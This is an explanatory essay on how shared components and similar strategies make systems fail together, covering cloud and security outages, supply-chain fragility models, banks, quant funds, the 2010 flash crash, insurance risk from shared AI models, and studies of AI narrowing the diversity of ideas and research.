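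Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because the faulty component ran on a large share of important computers, such as those at airlines, banks and hospitals. Computers with another firm's security product kept working, as did Macs. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered sooner from the same crash.

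CrowdStrike responded by releasing such files in stages, starting with small groups of customers. All its customers still use the same product, but for a few hours they run different versions, so a bad file should crash only the first group. Staggered releases can therefore provide some of the protection that different designs would give, at least against faults that show up immediately.

Amazon's October 2025 failure began with a safety measure. Programs find Amazon's database service through a directory of network addresses. Three copies of a program update this directory from separate locations, so that it stays correct if one location fails. One copy ran late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting old lists, then deleted that one. This left the database's entry empty, and programs in the region could no longer find the database. With only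 one copy, this conflict couldn't have happened. Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that systems become complex mainly in order to be robust, and that the complexity can then make them fragile in new ways.

Engineers restored the directory entry in under three hours, but the system that assigns work to Amazon's servers then had so many connections to renew at once that it stalled. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so the engineers had to work one out. Nine days later, Microsoft's cloud service failed for about eight hours for a different reason. A company able to run on either service could have stayed online through both failures.

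Cloudflare's November outage came from a file that its software uses to recognise automated visitors. To save time and memory, the software limited the file to 200 characteristics, well above the 60 or so it normally used. A change to a database filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit. Cloudflare was then replacing an old version of its software with a new one. The new version crashed and returned error pages, while the old one continued to deliver websites but misjudged which visitors were automated. In December a different fault stopped the old version but did not affect the new one.

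The two versions reacted differently to each shock, which is response diversity inside one company. This diversity limited the damage both times, although nobody had planned it for that purpose and customers could not switch versions when theirs failed. It will end when Cloudflare finishes replacing one version with the other.

### Did competition cause the dependence?

Apart from CrowdStrike's, these failures were over within a day. They show that a shared component can stop many organisations at once, which is the third link in the chain, but they provide little evidence about shocks that last for months.

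Shared platforms also spread repairs. When Amazon's engineers restored one directory entry, thousands of companies could reach the database again without doing anything themselves. Cloudflare caused its December outage while changing its network to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Without a shared network, each website would have had to install its own protection, and some would have done it late or not at all. But a shared platform loses this advantage when the fault stops the repair from reaching customers. CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready in little more than an hour, but some computers crashed before they could download it.

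The outages also don't show that companies would be better off with separate systems. Failures of a single firm's computers seldom make the news, so the public record is biased against shared systems. A hundred shops in a town might each lose 20 hours a year to faults in their own computers, at different times. If they all move to one provider that fails for 10 hours a year, each shop loses half as much time, and its owner has no reason to switch back. But the town now has 10 hours a year when no shop can serve anyone, and before it had almost none.

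We can't tell from market share alone how customers came to depend on a few suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60% of the world market for rented computing, possibly because they offered the best service, because large data centres are cheaper to run, or because leaving is expensive once a company has built its programs around one provider. Rules can also contribute. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft said that it couldn't close the inner parts of Windows to other firms' security software because of a 2009 understanding with the European Commission, which was meant to protect competition among those firms. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements. If Microsoft was right, a measure that preserved variety among security products also allowed a fault in one of them to crash the whole computer.

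Blaming competition would require evidence that companies with an independent backup lost business to companies without one. Such losses are plausible because a backup is expensive and rarely useful. A shop that loses all its sales during one fifteen-hour outage every year loses about 0.17% of its revenue, so it can justify spending at most that much on a second provider. But the same limit would apply to a shop with no competitors.

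## How can prudent firms and banks make an economy fragile?

A shop that loses very little revenue to outages has no good reason to pay for a second provider. But its customers also lose something when it can't serve them, and those losses don't appear in the shop's accounts. Many such decisions, each sensible for the firm that makes it, can leave a whole industry exposed. Even some decisions that make each firm safer can have this effect.

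### Stocks that nobody earns anything from

Suppose a factory spends \$100,000 a year on storage and interest to keep a month's supply of parts. Without this stock, it would run out of parts for a month once in a century and lose \$5 million. The stock therefore saves the factory an average of \$50,000 a year, so the owner would do better without it. If the factory's customers would lose another \$10 million in that month, the stock is worth \$150,000 a year to the factory and its customers together, more than it costs, but still only \$50,000 to the owner.

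Competition also pushes firms to hold less stock, because investors see a full warehouse as money that earns nothing and prefer firms that have spent it on new machines. This is partly why "just-in-time" delivery spread through manufacturing. Parts arrive shortly before workers need them, which works as long as the supplier can always deliver.

During the pandemic, carmakers could not get enough computer chips from their suppliers. They had all forecast lower car sales for 2020 and let their chip contracts lapse, and the chip factories used the free capacity for more profitable products. When people wanted cars again, the carmakers had no contracts and had kept too few chips in reserve in case their forecast was wrong.

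This kind of danger is easy to exaggerate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some people feared that hundreds of millions would starve, because decades of safe shipping had encouraged poor countries to rely on imported grain. One rough estimate of the possible loss was 24% of the world's wheat. This assumed that all Russian and Ukrainian exports would disappear, removing 8%, and that the world would lose 40% of its phosphate for fertiliser. Fields without phosphate would yield 40% less, removing another 16%.

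The phosphate figure was wrong. Russia mined about 13 million tonnes in 2020, less than 6% of the world total, and the 40% could at most describe its share of international trade. With the right figure, the fertiliser loss falls from 16% to about 2%. The wheat figure was also pessimistic. Russia and Ukraine exported about 59 million tonnes out of a world harvest of 760 million. Losing three-quarters of those exports would cut the world's supply by about 6%, as droughts do once or twice a decade. Both countries kept exporting, and famine on the feared scale did not follow. A 6% loss can still be very serious for a poor country that imports most of its wheat.

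Growing all food locally would not be safer either. Before long-distance trade in grain, one bad harvest could starve a region, because all the farms that supplied it had the same weather. Trade gives a town suppliers whose harvests are less likely to fail in the same year, but it also makes the town depend on ports, ships and peace.

### A supply network close to the edge

A firm that keeps little stock usually protects itself by buying from several suppliers. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) shows why an economy where every firm does this can still collapse after a small shock. The model covers complicated products such as aircraft, whose makers need specially designed parts and can't buy replacements off the shelf. Their suppliers need such parts too, and so on for many steps.

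Suppose each firm needs two kinds of part and has two possible suppliers for each. Let $x$ be the chance that a given supply link works, meaning that no strike, lost shipment or misunderstanding interrupts it, and let $r$ be the chance that a given supplier can produce at all. The firm then gets a part from a particular supplier with probability $xr$. It gets the part from neither supplier with probability $(1-xr)^2$. It needs both kinds of part, so it can produce with probability

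$$\left[1-(1-xr)^2\right]^2$$

This number becomes the $r$ of the firm's customers, who face the same calculation one step further along. Firms at the start of the chain need no special parts and can always produce. Applying the formula again and again gives the share of firms that can produce after each number of steps:

| Chance that a link works | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
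| 0.90 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 74% | 42% | under 0.1% |

When the links in a long chain worsen from 0.90 to 0.85, output at the end of the chain falls by about a tenth. A further drop to 0.80 reduces output to almost nothing.

A very long chain can keep producing only if customers can be as reliable as their suppliers, which requires the formula to give back the same $r$ that was put into it, for some $r$ above zero. Setting the formula equal to $r$ shows that such a value exists only if $x$ is at least 27/32, or about 0.84. At that threshold $r$ is 64/81, so about 79% of firms work, but just below it none do. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice. Having more suppliers for each part lowers the threshold, and needing more kinds of part raises it.

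The precipice exists only because each firm needs several kinds of parts. If each firm needed only one kind of part and could get it from either of two suppliers, the long-run share of working firms would be $(2x-1)/x^2$. This share is 94% when $x$ is 0.80 and falls gradually to zero as $x$ falls to 0.5.

A fire at one factory hardly affects total output in this model, because the economy has many firms and most have another supplier. A shock that makes every link slightly less reliable is more dangerous. Elliott and colleagues mention weaker enforcement of contracts by courts, tighter credit, and the congestion of the COVID-19 pandemic. Like the forest with well-placed firebreaks, the network withstands common shocks but is very sensitive to a less common one.

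Firms can spend money to make their links more reliable, for example on better contracts or closer checks. A planner for the whole economy would never stop spending near the precipice, because a little more there brings an enormous gain in output. A single firm is too small to produce that gain. It pays the full cost of a stronger link but keeps only its own extra profit, while its customers and their customers benefit without paying. When its suppliers become more reliable, it also has less need to spend on precautions.

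The outcome depends on how much firms earn from production compared with what reliable links cost. Firms spend enough to stay well away from the precipice when production is very profitable, and don't build reliable links at all when it is barely profitable. In a range between these extremes, their own choices bring the network to the precipice. If one product is fragile, every product that depends on it is fragile too.

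If competition lowers the profit on each sale, it might push a safe network into the fragile range. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't vary the strength of competition. But Capponi and colleagues find that policies which enhance competition can improve resilience. The firms in the model make different products, draw their suppliers at random and suffer independent breakdowns. They fail together because they depend on one another, not because they are alike, so counting different designs would not reveal the fragility.

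Real networks probably don't decline so sharply, because firms redesign products, find new suppliers and use their existing stock. The model allows none of this once a link has failed.

### What the 2011 earthquake did to distant firms

Researchers can rarely trace how a shock spreads through supply links, because most shocks hit many places at once. The earthquake and tsunami in north-eastern Japan in March 2011 were an exception. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used supplier and customer records covering about half of all Japanese firms to study what happened to companies outside the disaster area that had links to it.

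| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bought from them | 3.8 |
| Sold to them | 3.1 |
| Bought from their customers | 2.8 |
| Sold to their suppliers | 2.1 |

These figures are relative to the growth of firms with more remote links to the area. Those firms may also have suffered a little, in which case the true effects are larger.

Growth in the four prefectures fell by 2.2 percentage points. Their share of output suggests that this should have lowered national growth by only 0.1 points. Using an economic model fitted to the data, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 points, and that it would have lowered it by 0.21 if the area had had no supply links to the rest of Japan. Those links therefore account for more than half of the estimated damage. Other economists have put more weight on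 the long electricity shortage after the disaster, and both explanations could be partly right.

Firms in the rest of Japan presumably traded with the north-east because it was worthwhile, so the estimate doesn't mean that the country would be better off without the links. Half a point of growth in one year is a moderate loss to accept for the benefits of that trade, though a heavy one in a decade when the Japanese economy grew by 0.6% a year on average.

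The pigment factory in Manheim's account made Xirallic, which makes car paint glitter, according to CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011). The German company Merck KGaA made the pigment only at this plant, near the damaged Fukushima nuclear power station, and Chrysler, Toyota, General Motors and Ford all used it. Faced with the shortage, the carmakers limited orders for cars in certain shades of black, red and other colours. The plant reopened on 8 May, 58 days after the earthquake, and Merck expected normal output in June, according to CHEManager's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan*.

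For about two months, some buyers had to choose another colour. The harm was small because colour does not affect how a car runs, but losing the only source of brake parts would have stopped production.

The earthquake also changed what firms considered prudent. After 2011, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold larger stocks of chips, and early in the pandemic shortage it kept its factories running better than many competitors did. In this case, preparation gave the firm a competitive advantage because a second shock came while managers still remembered the first.

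### Two banks that copy each other's caution

A bank protects itself by spreading its money over different investments, much as the farmer with ten crops does. When every bank spreads its money in the same way, each becomes safer, but they become more likely to all fail together.

Suppose two independent investments each lose 10 with probability 0.1, lose 4 with probability 0.2, and otherwise lose nothing. A bank fails if it loses 7 or more. If two banks each put all their money into a different investment, each fails with probability 0.10, and both fail with probability 0.01.

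If both banks instead put half their money into each investment, each bank's loss is the average of the two investments' losses. If one investment loses 10 and the other nothing, the bank loses 5 and survives. It fails if both lose 10, which has a probability of 0.01, or if one loses 10 and the other 4, which has a probability of 0.04. Each bank's probability of failure has halved to 0.05. But the banks now own the same investments, so they always fail together, and the probability of a joint failure has risen from 0.01 to 0.05.

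Whether this exchange is bad for the economy depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. If one bank fails alone, the other can buy its loans and take over its customers. If both fail, neither can do this for the other. If a single failure causes a loss of 1 and a joint failure causes a loss of $k$, the expected loss is $0.18 + 0.01k$ with specialised banks and $0.05k$ with identical ones. The specialised banks are better for the economy only if $k$ is above 4.5.

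Each bank's risk has fallen by half, so a regulator who inspects each bank separately would approve of the identical portfolios. One who cares about the whole system might want the banks to stay different, but would then have to tell each of them to accept more risk.

With these numbers, however, the banks can avoid this problem by splitting their money unevenly. If a bank puts 60% into one investment and 40% into the other, it still fails when both lose 10. It also fails when the larger investment loses 10 and the smaller one loses 4, because its total loss is 7.6. But when the larger investment loses 4 and the smaller one loses 10, the bank loses only 6.4 and survives.

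| How the banks invest | Each bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| All in one, each bank in a different one | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Half in each | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 60% and 40%, both favouring the same one | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 60% and 40%, favouring different ones | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Each bank does best for itself with a 60–40 split between the two investments, and is indifferent to which one gets the 60%. The choice matters a good deal to the public, because joint failure is three times as likely if both banks favour the same investment. A regulator could ask them to favour different ones without making either bank worse off.

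This option disappears if the banks have slightly less money in reserve. If a bank fails at a loss of 6, the lowest risk it can reach is 0.05, and any portfolio with that risk makes it fail at exactly the same times as the other bank. The banks in this example then have to choose between their own safety and the system's.

### A bad week for similar funds

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful investment funds in America lost large amounts of money while the overall stock market was fairly calm. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week, and other funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

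The funds used computer models to buy shares they expected to do well and to bet against others they expected to do badly. The two sides were equal in size, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. Each fund typically had several hundred positions. Like the banks that held half of everything, it was well diversified on its own, but its portfolio had much in common with those of its rivals.

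In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that the losses began when one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on loans that had nothing to do with shares. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had bet against pushed their prices up. Other funds had made the same bets, so they lost money on both. Some reduced their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same directions. Prices largely recovered on Friday, 10 August, but funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery.

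Competition played a more direct role here than in most cases of shared failure. As more money went into the strategy and rivals chased the same opportunities, each trade earned less. Investors still expected their usual returns, so the funds borrowed more. Suppose a strategy earns 5% a year and investors expect 15%. Ignoring interest, a fund with \$100 of their money needs to invest \$300. If competition halves the strategy's return, the fund needs to invest \$600. A 5% fall in the portfolio then costs investors 30% of their money instead of 15%.

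Khandani and Lo tested whether funds had grown more similar by simulating a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's losers and bets against its winners. The strategy lost heavily in August 2007 but showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when a crisis hit a different group of funds. They take the difference as a sign that funds had become more closely connected, though they list several reasons besides competition for the strategy's falling profits, including better technology and calmer markets.

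In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) return to the episode with records of individual trades and date the start of the sales to July. They also find that market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, seem to have pulled back from 8 August. In their simulation, market makers who could hold shares for longer earned more that week, so patience and spare money were valuable because so many others lacked them.

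This is good evidence that similar strategies using borrowed money can fail together, and that competition can encourage both the similarity and the borrowing. But the evidence is indirect, because funds keep their positions secret. Khandani and Lo had to work from simulations and public data, and they describe their explanation as tentative. The damage was also limited, since funds with other strategies reported no major losses on the first two days and prices began to recover within the week. The variety of strategies across the financial industry seems to have contained a failure made worse by some funds using similar ones.

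### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff at the two American market regulators later traced much of the fall to one fund company's automated sale of 75,000 contracts tied to the stock market, worth about \$4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

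The program's designers presumably thought that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. These firms began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet together they ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. The contracts' price stopped falling after the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to come in.

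The high-frequency programs reacted to the same shock in much the same way, so they cushioned it far less than that many traders might be expected to. In that respect the crash resembles August 2007. But the selling program worked quite differently from the programs it sold to, and the crash came from how the two kinds interacted. A mixture of designs may be no safer than a single design if one of them misinterprets the others' activity.

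### AI errors and insurance

The programs in these two episodes followed rules that people had written. AI systems that learn by trial and error might arrive at a harmful rule on their own. Suppose two programs each manage half the money in a fund. If both leave the money in, each ends up with \$110. If only one withdraws, it gets \$100 and the other gets \$70, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply. If both withdraw, each gets \$85.

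Both programs do best if both stay. But suppose each starts training by choosing at random, so that it withdraws half the time. Staying then earns \$90 on average and withdrawing earns \$92.50, so both programs learn to withdraw. As each withdraws more often, staying becomes an even worse choice for the other. They end up with \$85 each, although neither copied the other and nothing was wrong with the fund. If each program had instead started with an estimate above 60% for the chance that the other would stay, both would learn to stay.

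Insurers have started to worry about joint failures that develop more slowly. *Different AI Services Can Make the Same Mistakes*, an article by Alexander Levi in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. The report, which draws on 50 interviews with experts between July and September 2026, warns that losses from AI errors could exceed what the insurance market can pay. Companies that buy AI services from different developers may still run into similar errors, because the services use the same underlying model, similar data or similar decision-making principles.

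A shared error of this kind may be hard to notice. When CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers, the failure was obvious within minutes. But an AI service that wrongly rejects loan applications keeps running, and companies discover the error one after another, through complaints and lawsuits. By then, as Levi explains, an insurer may owe money to many clients for a single fault.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs \$1 million. The average cost is \$10 million a year. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed \$20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and a fault in it affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and \$1 billion in the other. The average is still \$10 million a year, so past claims would give the insurer little reason to raise its prices.

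A little variety doesn't necessarily help. If the companies are spread evenly over three models that fail independently, the insurer must pay about \$333 million in roughly 3% of years. With \$20 million in reserve, it is three times as likely to go bankrupt as when everyone used one model. With \$400 million in reserve, it would go bankrupt only if two models failed in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.03%. If all the companies used one model, a failure would bankrupt the insurer even with that larger reserve.

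An insurer can't make this calculation unless it knows which models its clients depend on, and a client may not know either if it bought the service from a company that rents the model from someone else. The report therefore advises companies to ask suppliers what their services are built on. It also advises them not to rely on compensation alone, and to check whether they could reverse an AI system's decisions, replace it or switch it off without stopping important work. These are experts' judgements about a risk that has not yet produced a large wave of claims, so they are better evidence of what insurers fear than of how often such failures will happen.

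## Does automation make competitors more alike?

An insurer can cover 1,000 companies cheaply as long as they make different mistakes. If the companies all hand their decisions to the same AI model, they will make the same mistakes. It isn't obvious that automation leads companies to do this, because it gives competitors several reasons to become alike and a few to become different.

### Why automation might push rivals together

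The simplest reason automation makes competitors more alike is that programs are easy to copy. Firms copy each other's methods imperfectly, which preserves some variety, but every firm that adopts the same program gets the same design and the same faults.

The cost of developing software has the same effect. Suppose a new AI model costs \$2 billion to develop, and all customers together will pay \$7 billion for such models. If developers share the market equally, at most three can recover their costs. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the chains of companies behind AI products, states that a handful of well-resourced organisations dominate the creation of the most advanced models, and that customers who have built a product around one model's peculiarities may find it expensive to move to another.

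Automation also spreads good methods faster. If an AI assistant gives every firm the industry's standard answer, they could all end up with a mediocre solution, even if they never look at one another's methods. Fast copying had this effect in Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

Automation can also remove differences in human judgement. Loan officers at ten banks disagree about borderline applicants, so someone whom one bank rejects may get a loan at the next. If all ten banks use the same program, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be rejected by all of them. People who no longer practise a task may also lose the skill, and their company would then be unable to return to the old method the way seed companies went back to pulling tassels by hand after the corn blight of 1970.

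Finally, a program that tests a thousand versions of a product overnight needs a score it can calculate just as quickly. An online shop can find out in a day which of two pages sells more shoes, but not which supplier would keep delivering through a port strike. Rivals who all optimise the same quick score will tend to arrive at similar designs, and anything the score leaves out, such as a second supplier, will look like waste to them.

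### Why it might push them apart

Automation also makes it cheaper to create a design. Suppose five groups of customers each want a different kind of shoe. The groups have 1,000, 400, 200, 100 and 50 members, and a shoemaker earns \$10 from each customer before paying for the design. If a design costs \$3,000, only the two largest groups get the shoe they want. If AI cuts the cost to \$800, the four largest groups get theirs.

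Automation may make it easier for firms to explore products unlike those they already sell, and a program can tailor a product to each customer when a human designer would have had time to make only one version. Small firms may benefit most. A two-person company that can't afford a lawyer, a translator and a programmer may be able to use AI for some of their work. Newcomers often bring designs that established firms would not try.

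These gains can coexist with a loss of diversity in the underlying design. The four shoes may look different but come from the same design program and have the same weak point in the sole.

### Few suppliers or few designs?

The number of companies that sell a product is a poor guide to how many designs are in use. Suppose thirty companies of equal size sell AI services to hospitals. Eighteen of them rent model A, nine rent model B and three rent model C. A hospital sees thirty suppliers, but the formula for the effective number of types gives only about 2.5 models.

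Conversely, one supplier may offer several models that work quite differently, and customers may use a single model in very different ways. If that supplier goes bankrupt, all its customers lose their service at once, whereas a fault in one model affects only that model's users. Breaking up the company would reduce the danger of bankruptcy, but not the danger of a fault if its successors kept selling the same model.

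Frequent changes of market leader don't show whether a market is diverse, either. They suggest that suppliers compete hard and that customers can switch. But if nearly every customer moves to each new leader, one design dominates at any moment, even if it is a different one each year. The old leader's model is useful as a fallback only if someone keeps it running.

### Nine toys with the same name

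In the best-known experiment on AI and variety, Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung asked people to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. They randomly assigned people to work with ChatGPT, with a web search or without help, and found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* to see how much the ideas differed from each other.

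*New in Nature*, a summary by the researchers' own Mack Institute, reports that 94% of the toys people invented with ChatGPT shared concepts with other toys in the set. Nine people independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The toys people invented without AI were all different. Across five experiments, the ChatGPT ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons.

The 94% comes from a single task, so it may not be the usual size of the effect. One of the five experiments showed no clear drop. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that the researchers suggested that experiment's task left little room for variety anyway. It also notes that participants often typed similar requests, which would explain some of the overlap.

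People also seem to have changed little of what ChatGPT gave them. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced Lee and Chung's results in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* and found that participants who spent more time on their ChatGPT answers did not produce more creative answers.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had reported the same trade-off in 2024. In their study, readers gave higher ratings to short stories whose writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were more similar to one another.

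Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, argue that the usual way of measuring similarity between ideas exaggerates the gap between people and models. Software turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so the score reflects wording as well as meaning. Two people's recommendations to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity because they were phrased differently, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope scored 0.71.

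Deng and colleagues instead sorted ideas by kind of exercise, psychological need and product form, giving 810 possible combinations. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and ran 99 separate sessions with the model GPT-4o.

| Who produced the 990 ideas | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| 99 people | 208 |
| 99 sessions with GPT-4o | 89 |
| 99 sessions, each told to answer as a famous fitness entrepreneur | 164 |
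| 99 sessions, each told to answer as a randomly chosen ordinary person | 208 |

The gap between people and the plain model is still large on this measure, though the older measure puts it at roughly two to three times the size. The gap arises because the model began nearly every session in the same region. Within a session, people and the model moved on to new categories at almost exactly the same rate. In a second study, Deng and colleagues combined ordinary characters with an instruction to list short titles, revise them to be more different and only then write them out. With this combination, the model's sessions covered a wider range than people did.

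So a single model can supply as much variety as a crowd if prompted the right way. Most users presumably don't prompt models that way, and their default variety may be falling. Ten first ideas from ten people covered about 14 of the 28 categories, while ten from GPT-4o covered about 9 and ten from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered about 4. Ten identical ideas would cover 3. In contrast, Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025) reported an earlier improvement, with GPT-4 giving more varied ideas than GPT-3.5.

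Participants in these experiments lost nothing by having the same idea as someone else. But in a market, nine companies that launched the same toy would split its sales. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) expects this competitive pressure to restore some of the variety.

### Do scientists who use AI study fewer things?

Scientists compete for jobs, money and attention. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined how AI has changed what scientists study. The version that Nature accepted covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model read titles and abstracts to identify the papers that used AI, and its choices agreed well with those of human experts.

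Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar ones were close together, then measured how widely samples of them were spread. Samples of papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

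The amount of available data helped explain which topics attracted AI, while popularity, funding and the impact of earlier work did not. This fits the worry that automation favours whatever is easy to measure. Hao and colleagues compare the result to climbers who all take the same route up the same mountain, when there may be a higher one elsewhere.

Teams that used AI were also smaller, with two junior scientists on average compared with nearly three on other teams. Comparing teams can't show that AI caused this difference, but if it continues, fewer people will learn to do research without AI.

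The 4.63% narrowing is the difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the figure doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Most of the AI studied was older than chatbots. Hao and colleagues describe their results on language models as preliminary and say that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much two randomly chosen papers differ in their technical terms. This difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers became much more alike, but the trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

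Most of the apparent rise in similarity among health and life sciences papers after 2022 came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles that journals had begun to require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, the trend became much flatter. Their method pools heavy users of AI with people who never use it, so it could miss AI making its users' papers more alike.

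Other studies find that scientists have been working in more fields. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16% more than the earlier trend predicted. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

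A profession doesn't necessarily become more varied when each of its members works more broadly. If ten specialists in ten different fields all start working in all ten, each becomes broader, but they also become alike. The spread of papers across topics is a more relevant measure of the profession's variety, and after 2022 papers in the major fields were spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics.

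Zheng and colleagues compared scientists whose writing showed strong signs of AI with similar scientists whose writing showed almost none. The first group was already more adventurous before ChatGPT existed, and the difference grew afterwards. AI may have helped them explore, or adventurous people may have adopted it sooner. The turn towards unfamiliar literature was clearest among scientists in poorer countries where English is not the main language, probably because of changes in China. We would expect this if AI helps those who used to face the highest barriers, but the study can't show that it did.

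Scientists who use language models also seem to read more widely. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that those who adopted the models for drafting produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background, and cited more diverse work, including books and less-cited papers.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of AI. A biologist who needs a large dataset to train an image-recognition program has to choose a topic that has one, but a biologist who uses a chatbot to understand an unfamiliar paper can work on almost any topic.

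### Go players find new moves and then share them

Go is a two-player board game that professionals play for large prizes. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and within a year or so players could study with programs stronger than any human.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each game they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had recorded before, and they counted an earlier one as greater novelty. After 2016 these moves came earlier, and the quality of play, as judged by a strong program, rose sharply, having changed little for decades.

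The players did more than repeat moves they had memorised from the programs. About 60% of their moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games have reached a position that no one could have memorised.

AI may lead people to try more new moves, but *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that openings became less varied after a strong program became public in February 2017. The study examined the standard patterns that players use in each corner of the board, defined by the first eight moves there, in about 52,500 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns had accounted for 8 to 13% of play for 15 years. After the program's release, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37%.

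Choi and colleagues also summed the squares of all the patterns' shares, and this sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by the sum gives another measure of the effective number of patterns, which fell from about 200 to about 20.

Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Shin and colleagues measure novelty by comparing each game with past games, while Choi and colleagues measure diversity by comparing games from the same year. If every bakery in a town replaced its old bread with the same new loaf, novelty would be high but there would be no diversity.

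The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns accounted for 67% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 53% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players are better at understanding moves that a program can't explain. Stronger competition at the top could produce the same result. Players now spend less time on these patterns and more on the later game, where preparation helps less, so some of the variety may now appear there.

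Neither study has a control group, since there is no comparable group of Go players without AI, but the sudden change after many stable years makes other causes less likely. The convergence has done no obvious harm. The rules of Go stay the same from year to year, so no shock has tested the smaller set of openings.

### What happens inside a firm

Evidence about firms is thinner. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a Cambridge student's entry for an essay prize on risk, argues that AI leads a company's employees to make the same mistakes, because hiring software selects similar people who then defer to the same AI advice. It cites an experiment with 1,372 participants in which about 80% followed AI recommendations even when these were wrong. In another, with 758 management consultants, using AI raised the quality of work by 40% on tasks the AI was good at but lowered performance by 19 percentage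 points on a task beyond its abilities.

Hatmi relies on a rule about group judgements. If $g_i$ is person $i$'s guess, $\bar g$ the average of $n$ guesses and $t$ the true value, then

$$(\bar g - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2$$

The group's error equals the average individual error minus the variety of the guesses. Suppose three managers estimate how many loaves a bakery will sell tomorrow, and the right answer is 100:

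| Guesses | Average individual error | Variety | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100 and 135 | 542 | 517 | 25 |
| All follow a program that predicts 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All follow a program that predicts 103 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With the first program, the average manager is more accurate, but the group is less accurate. The group gets worse only when the loss of variety outweighs the gain in individual accuracy. Hatmi writes that the group's error rises automatically when AI lowers individual error and destroys variety, but in the last row the program is accurate enough that the group's error doesn't rise.

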